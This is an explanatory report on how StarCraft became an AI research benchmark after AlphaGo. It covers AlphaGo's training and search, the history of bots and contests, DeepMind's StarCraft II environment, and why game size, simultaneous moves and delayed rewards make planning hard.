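# Why real-time strategy games became a research frontier for AI after AlphaGo

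## What is a real-time strategy game, and what had AlphaGo shown?

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players build economies and armies and fight one another, all acting at the same time instead of taking turns. The best-known RTS series is StarCraft, a science-fiction war game by the American company Blizzard Entertainment, which released the first game in 1998 and StarCraft II in 2010. Professionals play both games in tournaments for prize money. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers had been writing programs to play the first game for years, but the series became far more prominent in their field after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. By November DeepMind had announced that it would open StarCraft II to AI research. But playing StarCraft is very different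 from playing Go, and AlphaGo's methods were closely fitted to Go.

### One match of StarCraft

Competitive StarCraft is mostly played one against one. Each player starts by choosing one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues count 30 to 35 types of units and buildings for each race in the first game, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*. Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to make, Zerg units are weak but cheap and quick to make, and Terran units are in between. *AI's Next Move*, a 2017 article in CNRS News from France's national research centre, compares this to a game of chess in which White and Black have entirely different pieces.

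Each player starts with a base and a few workers, who gather the minerals and gas that the player spends on everything else. An extra worker brings a net gain only after it has gathered enough to cover its own price, while a soldier can fight immediately but gathers nothing. Buildings unlock further purchases. A Terran player who wants marines, the basic infantry, must first build a supply depot and then a barracks. Later buildings unlock stronger units, and research improves the units a player already has.

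Players call managing the economy, production and strategy "macro". No macro choice is safe. A player can rush by quickly raising a small army and attacking as early as possible. This may end the match if the opponent has spent everything on workers and a second base. If the opponent has prepared a defence, the rush usually fails and leaves the attacker poorer than the opponent. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its later StarCraft program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors, where no single strategy is best.

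StarCraft has a fog of war, which means that players see only what lies near their own units and buildings. Units on low ground also cannot see up onto high ground. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit across the map to look, which players call scouting. If the scout finds several barracks and few workers, the opponent is probably preparing a rush. Once the scout dies or leaves, the player can no longer see the base and has to act on a memory that is going out of date. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, listed this need to remember over long periods among the things that make the game hard.

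A game has imperfect information when players must act without seeing its full state. Card games such as poker are the usual example, since players bet without seeing each other's hands. Chess has perfect information because both players can see the whole board. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) also counts simultaneous moves as imperfect information, because each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. StarCraft has both hidden units and simultaneous moves.

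When two armies meet, the player switches to controlling individual units, which players call micro. They pull a damaged unit back from the front, have several units fire at the same target, or have fast units shoot, retreat and shoot again so that slower enemies never reach them. According to Ontañón and colleagues, a good micro player keeps units alive longer, while a good macro player usually has the larger army.

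Players must divide their time between macro and micro, because the game does not pause for a battle. A barracks back at the base stays idle until the player gives it an order, and the screen shows only part of the map in detail. In recordings of 800,000 *StarCraft II* games between human players, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) found that the most frequent action was moving the camera, at 43% of all actions.

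A player wins by destroying every building the opponent has. A match may last a few minutes, if an early attack succeeds, or as long as an hour. Only the final result counts, and a purchase in the third minute may be the reason a player loses the decisive battle in the twentieth. Professionals review recordings of their matches, even the ones they won, because only the recordings show them what the fog of war hid during play.

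### How AlphaGo played Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds some of the opponent's stones captures them and removes them from the board. Both players can see the whole board, and chance plays no part.

Chess programs had long chosen moves by tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the present position, combined with an evaluation that scores each resulting position. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue used this method to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go positions were harder to evaluate. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but nobody found a comparable rule of thumb for Go, where, as Plaat explains, the strategic effects of a stone typically lie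 further ahead than a search can look. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, was a partial solution. It scores a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. Go programs reached strong amateur level with this method and stayed there for years.

AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted step by step during training. One network proposed moves and another estimated who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how both networks were trained.

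AlphaGo's developers began with imitation learning, which means training a system to predict what human players did in recorded games. The network receives a position from an old game, such as the board just before move 40, and predicts where the human played next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the human's move more probable. The team used 30 million positions from an online Go server. The resulting policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move, correctly predicted the human's move in 57% of positions not used in training. The best earlier result from other groups was 44.4%.

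A network trained only to predict human moves will copy weak moves along with strong ones. The team therefore trained it further with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a reward. The network played whole games, receiving +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training made the moves of won games more probable and those of lost games less so. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. The team drew each opponent at random from a pool of these versions to keep the network from adapting too narrowly to its current self. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move and the network did not look ahead at all.

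The second kind of network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome. To avoid this, the team had the policy network play against itself and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game.

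During a match, AlphaGo uses its networks to guide a search. It starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring those to which the policy network gives a high probability and those that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. At the end of the line, it scores the position with the value network, plays a quick game from there to the finish, and blends the network's score with the game's result. It then updates the average score of every move along the line. After many passes, it plays the move that the search visited most often. In the team's tests, blending the two scores worked better than using either alone, and won at least 95% of games against the other variants.

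The network trained on human games proposed moves inside this search. It worked better in that role than the self-play network, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore still relied on human games when it played, as well as at the start of its training.

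In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. A stronger version played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1. Experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach that level. The most famous moment came in the second game, when many spectators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake. According to an account that Plaat quotes, Fan Hui later examined the program's data, which indicated that a human would hardly have considered the move and that AlphaGo had predicted a different move until Lee played his previous stone. Imitating human play would probably not have produced the move, which AlphaGo found through search.

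AlphaGo had shown that a program could surpass the best human players in a game for which nobody could write down what makes a position good, and that it could do so with training methods that were not specific to Go.

### What the later programs did without

DeepMind then built programs that did without several things AlphaGo had needed. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented a program of the same name that used no human games. It started from random play, learned only by playing itself, and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a single algorithm that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning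 with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which was not given the rules and instead learned its own model of what follows from a move and used that model to search.

This generality had limits. AlphaZero used one method for all its games, but the team trained a separate instance for each. MuZero widened the range to 57 Atari video games, but Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that their method did not directly address games of imperfect information such as poker.

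That restriction goes back to AlphaGo. In 2016, Silver and colleagues defined their problem as a game in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance does not affect the outcome of a move, and one side's gain equals the other's loss. A StarCraft duel also ends with a winner and a loser, apart from occasional ties. (Plaat lists StarCraft as a game in which gains and losses need not cancel out, but that label fits matches among several players better than duels.) However, StarCraft players do not take turns, and neither player in a duel can see the whole position.

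The two games also differ in how much a simulator can help a player. Go's rules allow a program to simulate the game perfectly with very little computation, and AlphaGo needed only two millionths of a second to choose a move in its quick playouts. StarCraft II's engine needs more computation, but Vinyals and colleagues could run it at more than ten times normal speed, which makes it practical to train a program on a great many matches. Using the engine to look ahead during a match is harder, because a simulation needs a complete position to start from and the fog hides part of it.

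In the table below, the length of a Go game comes from Silver and colleagues and the StarCraft figures from Vinyals and colleagues.

| Property | Go | StarCraft II, one against one |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Players alternate, one stone at a time | Both act at once, and the game runs on if a player does nothing |
| What is visible | The whole board | Only what lies near a player's own units and buildings |
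| Number of commands | One kind: place a stone on one of at most 361 points | About 300 kinds, many of which also need a point on the screen |
| Length | About 150 moves | A few minutes to an hour, often with thousands of actions |
| Fast simulator | Yes, exact and cheap enough for looking ahead during play | Yes for training, at more than ten times normal speed; during play the full starting position is missing |

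## Who made these games a test of AI, and why did laboratories take them up after 2016?

University researchers proposed RTS games as a test of AI more than a decade before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. By the time DeepMind took an interest in StarCraft, the researchers had a list of unsolved problems, free software for connecting programs to the game, and annual contests in which those programs played each other, but the programs were still weak. After 2016, companies brought money, publicity and new learning methods, and DeepMind also brought in the game's publisher.

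### The first calls for research

Laird and van Lent (2001), two researchers at the University of Michigan, made the general case for video games in *Human-Level AI's Killer Application*. They had complained in a conference version a year earlier that few people were working directly on human-level AI, though it was one of the field's basic goals. They proposed commercial games as the place for this work. Game worlds were becoming more complex and realistic, so researchers could approach the goal in steps. *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) adds the practical point that a game offers a complex world without the cost and mess of running a real robot.

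Laird and van Lent also expected game companies to start competing on AI, because the race for better graphics seemed to be over. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1* later said that this "didn't quite work out". Robertson and Watson found that studios seldom used academic work. Academics were trying to build programs that win, while studios wanted opponents that people enjoy playing against.

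Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, narrowed the proposal to RTS games in a short conference paper in 2003. He and Furtak published the full version, *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, a year later. It opens with the puzzle of why computer opponents in RTS games were poor by human standards, when the games had been on sale for more than ten years and an ordinary computer could carry out a billion operations a second.

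Buro and Furtak gave three reasons for the slow progress of AI in RTS games. First, RTS games have many units, hidden information and a fast stream of small actions. The best game-playing programs had mastered slow, turn-based games with perfect information, where most moves affect the whole board and a computer can beat a human planner by working through the possibilities. Second, graphics sold games, so studios left only about 15% of processor time and memory for AI. Third, researchers had no way to compete with each other. Rivalry among programmers had driven progress in chess, but building an RTS game takes a lot of work, and companies were reluctant to let outside programs play theirs.

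The paper lists seven research problems:

- planning against an opponent in real time
- deciding under uncertainty
- modelling opponents and learning from them
- reasoning about space and time
- managing resources
- finding paths for hundreds of moving units
- cooperating with allies

A match of Warcraft II, an earlier Blizzard game, illustrates several of these problems at once. Strips of trees closed off each player's corner of the map, and a gold mine lay in the centre. The human player soon saw that cutting through the trees at once would secure the mine. The computer player began cutting only after it had run out of gold, and it lost. Buro and Furtak thought a strong program might be only a couple of years away, and they expected the research to benefit military command systems as well as games.

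Buro's group built Open Real-Time Strategy (ORTS), a free game engine it had conceived in 2001, to give researchers something to compete on. In commercial RTS games of the time, each player's computer ran the whole match and hid the opponent's side, so a player could cheat by revealing the map. ORTS kept the full state of the match on a server and sent each player only what that player's units could see. Researchers could define their own units and rules, and their programs could give an order to every unit at every step. *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) describes the four annual contests held with ORTS from 2006 to 2009, which had separate events for the full game and for tasks such as gathering resources and fighting small battles.

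### Researchers move to StarCraft

In 2009 a software library called BWAPI (Brood War Application Programming Interface) gave researchers a way to connect outside programs, or bots, to StarCraft itself. The bots could read the state of a match and issue commands. The library is named after Brood War, the expanded version of the first StarCraft. Jay writes in *StarCraft bots*, a web page last updated in March 2016, that fans, not Blizzard, built BWAPI by analysing the game's compiled code, and that contests were possible partly because the game was old and Blizzard had stopped trying to control unauthorised software.

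Ben Weber, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first StarCraft AI contest in 2010 at AIIDE, an academic conference on AI and digital entertainment. Seventeen bots entered the full game. The 2011 contest drew 18 bots from seven countries, 13 from universities and five from independent teams. It ran 2,360 matches on 20 computers over four days. The organisers required entrants to release their source code so that others could build on it. Blizzard donated signed copies of StarCraft II as prizes.

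Most of these bots followed scripted rules that their programmers took from expert play, and used a more sophisticated method for one or two tasks. UAlbertaBot, which came second in 2011, used search to plan the order in which it built things. The 2011 winner, Skynet, calculated routes that kept its units from being surrounded. No bot had a comparable method for overall strategy.

In a 2011 exhibition match, the bot Skynet lost easily to Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who would later lead DeepMind's work on the game. Skynet opened well, but it sent an early attack against a base defended by siege tanks and did not detect that the attack could not succeed. In the last battle, it fired at Vinyals's medics and let the tanks advance. In comments that Buro and Churchill quote, Vinyals praised the bot's economy and most of its unit control, but criticised its strategic decisions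 and lack of scouting.

Several bots in the 2011 contests won by making the same early attack every game, since their opponents could not keep a record of earlier games. For 2012 the organisers let bots store data between matches, which made a repeated attack easier to counter.

StarCraft bots were still far below expert level in 2016. The online ladder iCCup ranked players from E (lowest) through D, C, B and A to "Olympic". On this scale, Ontañón and colleagues' 2013 survey placed the best bots between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+. In March 2016, during AlphaGo's match with Lee, Weber still rated the best bots at D+ in *DeepMind Challenges for StarCraft*.

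Matches against people showed the bots' weaknesses. At the 2015 AIIDE contest, an expert called Djem5 played seven games against the top three bots and, according to Jay, made them look helpless in every one. Jay thought the bots could beat an average player once, but that the player would usually find a winning plan by the second game. In one recorded match, a bot's units ran into long-range tank fire and retreated. Once they could no longer see the tanks, they ran back into range as if the tanks were gone, and they did this repeatedly.

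### The laboratories arrive

The morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis mentioned StarCraft in an interview with The Verge (Byford, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). He called Go the pinnacle of perfect-information games and said no-limit poker and StarCraft were difficult in other ways. Asked whether he wanted to beat StarCraft, he answered "Maybe". He said games interested DeepMind only as an efficient way to test algorithms that it eventually wanted to use on real problems. The next day, Fortune reported his remark about StarCraft in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Project May Start Playing Video Games* (Groden, 2016).

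Weber welcomed the idea but pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from an enormous number of simulated games, and that StarCraft's closed code made simulations hard to run. He also noted that most competitive players had moved on from the first StarCraft to newer games.

Facebook published first, in September 2016, when Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues proposed StarCraft battles as a benchmark for reinforcement learning in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*. Their program controlled armies of up to 15 units. Many learning programs explore by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a random one. Facebook's program instead varied the policy that chose the actions, and it learned useful tactics in battles where two standard algorithms struggled.

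DeepMind and Blizzard announced their partnership in November 2016 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention. Vinyals's reasons were mostly about the abilities a StarCraft program would need: memory, long-term planning, and changing a plan when new information arrives. Even a simple order such as building a new base requires a player to coordinate the camera, mouse and available resources. Vinyals also called the game a bridge to "the messiness of the real-world". He credited the Brood War community's earlier work and admitted that DeepMind was a long way from challenging a professional.

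Blizzard hoped AI programs might become coaches or teachers for players, as Chris Sigaty, its production director for StarCraft II, told MIT Technology Review.

In the same month Facebook released TorchCraft, which connected the first StarCraft to Torch, a widely used software package for machine learning. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016) argued that most recent work on learning to act had used tasks where the program sees everything, rewards come quickly and there are few actions to choose from. StarCraft had none of these features. TorchCraft built on the fans' BWAPI and did not need Blizzard's help. Two of its makers, Gabriel Synnaeve and Florian Richoux, also came from the existing community and had co-written the 2013 survey with Ontañón.

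The Chinese company Alibaba joined the research in March 2017, working with University College London. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017) treated each unit in a battle as a separate learner and let the units exchange information through a shared neural network. The problem was difficult because it grows exponentially as units are added.

Facebook and Alibaba had both started with battles. A battle is much easier to learn from than a full match, because it ends quickly and its result depends on decisions made moments earlier. When Vinyals and colleagues published DeepMind's tools in August 2017, they knew of no attempt to learn a full RTS game by reinforcement learning alone.

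### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

DeepMind and Blizzard's release, the StarCraft II Learning Environment, contained a version of the game for Linux, which most research computers use; an interface through which programs could control the game; and PySC2, a further layer of software designed for learning programs. PySC2 presents the match as a stack of simple maps, each showing one feature, such as the height of the ground or who owns each unit. A program has to select units and move the camera much as a person does. The release also included recorded human games and seven mini-games, each isolating a skill such as collecting minerals or training marines.

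To show how hard StarCraft II was, the team trained three kinds of neural network to play it. Each training run covered 4.8 billion game steps, or nearly seven years of play at the game's "fast" speed. In the full game, the networks played against the easiest level of the game's built-in scripted opponent, and none of them learned to win a match.

The networks failed in different ways depending on how they were rewarded. Some received a reward only for the final result. The best of these learned to avoid losing by lifting its buildings off the ground, which Terran players can do, and moving them out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Others were rewarded with the game's running score, which rises as a player gathers resources. Most of them left their first workers mining and built nothing more. Interfering with the workers lowered the score, and the networks never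 learned that spending the minerals could eventually bring in more.

Results on the mini-games were more mixed. The table compares the average score of the best trained network with those of a DeepMind game tester at novice level and a player at Grandmaster level, the top tier of StarCraft II's ranked ladder. The figures are from Vinyals and colleagues.

| Mini-game | Best trained network | Novice | Grandmaster |
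|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marine to a marked spot | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards with two marines | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and defeat scattered Zerglings | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches with a group of marines | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The networks matched or beat the novice at moving to a spot and in two of the three combat tasks. They did worst at building marines, which requires a long chain of steps from gathering minerals to training soldiers. On that task, the best of many networks the team generated with random settings averaged 8 marines, slightly more than any trained network.

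These results supported DeepMind's claim that StarCraft II was beyond existing methods. But they were only a starting point, because the networks for the full game, unlike AlphaGo, had no human games to imitate.

### Scientific and social reasons

Buro and Churchill argued that RTS games were attractive for research because people played them well despite their complexity. Human players reason about space and time, plan far ahead and guess what an opponent intends, and no program could yet do this. Human success shows that good play is possible with limited computation, which gives researchers reason to look for a method.

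This argument, like those about hidden information and long plans, applies to the whole genre, so it does not explain why researchers chose StarCraft. ORTS also had fog of war, economies and simultaneous action. It was free and built for research, whereas StarCraft was a closed commercial product that researchers could access only through BWAPI, a fan-made library. Yet they moved to StarCraft within about a year of BWAPI's release.

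StarCraft already had a community of players and researchers. Robertson and Watson point to its professional scene, its large supply of recorded games and its opponents at every level of skill. Researchers could measure a bot against an existing ladder and learn from experts' recorded games. They also shared code and data, so newcomers could build on existing work.

With StarCraft II, researchers also gained the publisher's cooperation. Weber had worried in March 2016 about closed code, but by November Blizzard was building an interface with DeepMind. Blizzard also had a central store of recorded matches from its online ladder, which fans of the first game could not supply. Vinyals and colleagues expected their collection to grow to millions of matches.

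The researchers' own histories also help explain why StarCraft came to mind so readily. Vinyals had played it professionally. He told MIT Technology Review that he had played "in quite a serious way" and could vouch as a player that the game was interesting. Hassabis had worked on commercial games such as Theme Park as a teenager and later ran his own studio.

StarCraft could also bring the research a large audience. Professionals already played the game in front of large live and televised crowds, and Hassabis told Byford that it was popular in South Korea, where AlphaGo was playing. On the morning of that interview, a Google representative told him that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. DeepMind did not list publicity among its reasons, so how much it influenced the decision is a matter of inference.

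Some of the social advantages also had scientific value. Vinyals and colleagues noted that a commercial game's designers set its difficulty for human players, which prevents researchers from adjusting the test to suit their own algorithm. Professional players provide a standard that no laboratory controls. ORTS lacked both safeguards, since researchers wrote its rules and few people outside the field played it.

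### The fruit fly of AI

AI researchers had built a field around a popular game before. When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess in 1965, he called chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories because it is simple and convenient, and because what they learn from it also applies to more complicated animals. Kronrod's phrase became a standard defence of chess research.

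In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues that clear rules alone do not explain the success of chess as a research subject, since checkers and Go also have them. Chess had a written notation, which let researchers feed a century of recorded games into a computer, and a rating system, which let them measure small improvements. It also had tournaments, prestige and public drama, and many early computer scientists played it. StarCraft later offered close counterparts to nearly all of these: recorded games, online ladders, televised tournaments and researchers who played it.

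Ensmenger objects that a convenient test subject steers the field that adopts it. The fruit fly suited the study of heredity, so that work flourished while geneticists neglected embryology. In chess, the convenient method was minimax, a tree search that works backwards from scored positions, assuming each side will choose its best move. Minimax was easy to program and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned programs that tried to pick out a few promising moves, as people do.

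Chess programs kept improving, but Ensmenger argues they contributed little to the theory of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the same complaint after Deep Blue's victory. He compared computer chess to genetics and wrote that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

The evidence for this criticism is strong on chess and weaker on AI as a whole. Ensmenger documents how minimax displaced its rivals in computer chess, but nobody can know what the same researchers would have discovered working on something else. He blames chess less than the way minimax came to define it, and reports that some researchers hoped Go would be more productive because minimax worked badly there. AlphaGo partly confirmed their view, since it needed learned judgement as well as search.

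The criticism suggests that a StarCraft program might win matches through a shortcut that taught researchers little. One such shortcut, the repeated early attack, had already appeared in the early bot contests, and the organisers changed the rules to discourage it. Speed was a more serious concern, because a computer can give far more orders per minute than a person can. DeepMind said in its announcement that very fast control "doesn't necessarily demonstrate intelligence", and that programs would therefore have to play within human limits on actions per minute.

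### Who could afford to take part

University researchers and hobbyists had settled on StarCraft as a test of AI by about 2010, before rich laboratories took it up. A student could then enter a contest with an ordinary computer, and the 2011 entrants included a whole AI class from Berkeley.

The laboratories did much to present StarCraft as the natural successor to Go, but they did not all agree. Microsoft was adapting Minecraft, a game about building and exploring, for AI experiments, and OpenAI chose Dota 2, a team battle game. Hassabis had listed both poker and StarCraft as remaining challenges. Some critics rejected games altogether. Ensmenger cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued in 1990 that AI should turn from manipulating symbols to dealing with the physical world.

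Money mattered much more once the aim was to learn the full game. Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind could not have built AlphaGo in the time it took without Google's computers, and StarCraft needed still more computing power. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II program, trained for 44 days on 3,072 cores of Google's specialised AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Other teams tried to reduce the computing power required but still needed thousands of processors. DeepMind had made the software available to everyone, but most researchers could not afford to use it on the same scale.

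Researchers with less money could study a single part of the game, such as combat, let scripts handle some decisions, or use a simpler game that ran faster. Huang and colleagues chose μRTS, a small RTS game made for research. They trained a program for about 60 hours on one machine with one graphics processor, and on the one map they used, it beat every bot they tested from earlier μRTS contests. The program still had to gather resources, build an army and fight, but it could see the whole map because Huang and colleagues didn't use the game's option to hide information from players.

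## Why is planning in StarCraft harder than planning in Go?

A planning program has to compare possible futures. StarCraft has far more of them than Go because a player can choose from many more commands, can give them at many more moments, and faces an opponent who acts at the same time. Researchers often start with the size of the game because it is easy to quantify.

### Counting positions and moves

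The most quoted estimate comes from Ontañón and colleagues. They took a map of 128 by 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 places to stand, and assumed 400 units, the upper end of what a match normally contains. The number of possible placements is then

16,384^400 ≈ 10^1685.

The comparable figures are about 10^170 positions for Go, 10^80 for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker and 10^50 for chess. Plaat still gives the same figure for StarCraft in 2026.

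The estimate leaves out each unit's health, energy and current orders, which would make it larger. It also overcounts, because it treats two identical marines swapping places as a new position. If all 400 units were interchangeable, the total would fall to about 10^817. With 50 units, the low end of the survey's range, the original calculation gives about 10^211.

Another way to measure a game is by its length and its branching factor, which is the number of moves available at a typical moment. If a program looks *d* moves ahead with *b* choices at each move, there are *b*^*d* possible continuations. For StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues assumed that a player controls 50 to 200 units and each has about ten sensible actions in every frame, the game's smallest unit of time. That gives between 10^50 and 10^200 combinations of actions per frame. A 25-minute match at 24 frames per second lasts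 36,000 frames.

Other researchers' counts for the same series differ widely because they depend on how a program gives its commands. Vinyals and colleagues put the count at about 10^8 for StarCraft II when a program points and clicks as a person does. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind project, puts it at about 10^26 because its interface lets one command go to any chosen group of units. The table adds figures for chess, Go and the team battle game Dota 2 from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

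| Game and way of counting | Choices at each step | Steps in a typical game |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 |
| Dota 2, one character | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 20,000 |
| StarCraft II, pointing and clicking | about 10^8 | many thousands |
| StarCraft II, one command to any group of units | about 10^26 | about 15,000 |
| StarCraft, separate orders to every unit | 10^50 to 10^200 | about 36,000 |

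### Why size alone proves little

A game can have a huge number of possible moves and still be easy. Imagine a game in which one player places 400 numbered counters anywhere on a board of 128 by 128 squares, and wins if counter number 1 is in the left half. The player has 16,384^400 possible moves, the same as the survey's figure for StarCraft, but a small child could win every time because all that matters is which half counter 1 is in.

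Much of StarCraft's size comes from differences that almost never change who wins, such as whether a marine moves one square to the left during a quiet minute. People ignore such differences without effort. Weber points out that human players cut down their choices by following memorised opening sequences and grouping units into squads.

But some small differences do matter. Moving a unit one square can put it within range of a siege tank, and placing a building one square off can leave a gap for the enemy to run through. A good player knows when a single square matters, and a program has to get that knowledge from its programmers or from experience.

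Useless options make learning by trial and error much harder for a program. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues on the small research game μRTS. With the same rules and opponents, their network won 82% of its games when the software blocked invalid commands in advance, and none when it did not. A person would never have considered most of those commands, but without the block the network had to learn that each one was worthless.

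The number of possible actions in StarCraft is therefore better evidence about which methods will struggle than about how hard the game is. It rules out any method that has to try every action and slows down any method that starts by acting at random.

### What stops AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating continuations from the current position, and that procedure depends on several features of Go that StarCraft lacks.

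Go players take turns, so a search can consider a move, then the replies to it, then the answers to those replies. StarCraft players act simultaneously. A program that searches rock-paper-scissors as though the players took turns will wrongly conclude that whoever moves first always loses and whoever moves second always wins. The best policy is to pick each option at random a third of the time, and a search that returns one best move cannot find it. The search would need a table of results at each point in the tree, with a row for each of its own options and a column for each of the opponent's, and would have to work out the best mixture from that table. The table has 62,500 entries if each player has 250 options, and 10^16 if each has 10^8.

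StarCraft's commands also take time to carry out. A move in Go takes effect immediately, but a barracks in StarCraft takes a while to build, and dozens of other orders start and finish in the meantime.

AlphaGo's policy network could give a probability to every legal move because a Go board has only 361 points. A network playing StarCraft cannot list all 10^26 possible commands, so it has to build each one from parts, such as the kind of order, the units that carry it out and the target.

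Planning in StarCraft is also harder because the game has many more steps. One minute of StarCraft contains 1,440 frames. Even if a player had only two options in each frame, a search one minute deep would involve about 10^433 continuations. An entire game of Go, with 250 choices for each of 150 moves, has about 10^360.

The program also has very little time to plan. A chess player may have minutes for a move, but a StarCraft match advances one frame every 42 milliseconds. If a plan takes two seconds to compute, the position it was based on is about 48 frames old by the time the plan is ready. In a real match, the fog of war also hides part of the position from which the simulation should start.

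Ontañón and colleagues concluded that standard tree search could not be applied without some abstraction or simplification. Mathieu and colleagues later tested a simplified search in StarCraft II, using a version of MuZero, AlphaGo's successor that learns its own model of the game. Their programs learned only from recorded human games. The search considered only a small sample of commands that the network rated as likely, and it used the learned model instead of the game engine. It chose only the kind of command and the delay before the next one, while a network trained to imitate people chose the other details of each command.

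Using this search during play raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1425 to 1578. A player with that advantage should win about 71% of the time. The team also tried using the search during training, so that the network would learn from the search's choices, as AlphaZero and MuZero do. But the network collapsed into repeating a few commands whose value it overestimated. Mathieu and colleagues think the search reached commands that were rare or missing in the human games, where the value estimates were unreliable. Their program learned from recordings, so it could not discover these errors by playing new games and losing. The failure may therefore be due as much to that training method as to StarCraft.

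### Rewards that come too late

Long games are a problem for learning as well as for search, because the result comes long after many of the decisions that caused it. The learning system has to work out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame, a task researchers call credit assignment.

Most reinforcement learning programs give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward by a discount, a number slightly below 1, once for every step that separates it from the decision. With a discount of γ, a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^*k* of its full value. Very small changes in the discount have large effects over a long game:

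| Discount per step | Weight after 150 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99993 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

A discount factor of 0.99 would be workable in Go, where the first move would still receive about a fifth of the credit for a win 150 moves later. In a game of 10,000 steps, the same discount factor would leave the opening with no usable signal. It would have to be about 0.99993 for a reward 10,000 steps away to keep half its weight.

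Raising the discount factor is easy, but it makes the learning signal noisier because the final result then counts towards thousands of decisions at once. Training penalizes a sensible purchase if the player loses a battle ten minutes later through clumsy control, and the program needs many games for such accidents to average out.

OpenAI Five, which Berner and colleagues trained to play Dota 2, used a discount factor of 0.9993 for part of its training, which corresponds to a horizon of about three minutes. With that discount, a win 20,000 steps away counts for less than a millionth of its value. The team therefore also rewarded events along the way, such as gathering resources, and found these rewards important for successful training. Lengthening the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes improved the program's play.

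Intermediate rewards can mislead a program, as they did when DeepMind's early StarCraft II networks left their workers mining and built nothing. Another option is a value network, like the one AlphaGo used to estimate who was winning, which can credit a decision before the game ends if the estimated chance of winning rises soon afterward. But the network still has to learn its estimates from the final results of games, which come long after the decisions.

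### Planning with fewer choices

Buro and Furtak had already proposed a way to handle the size of RTS games in 2004. They wrote that planning in "micro actions", such as moving one step north, takes too much computation. A program should search a simplified version of the game, then translate the resulting plan into detailed commands. Researchers call this simplification abstraction.

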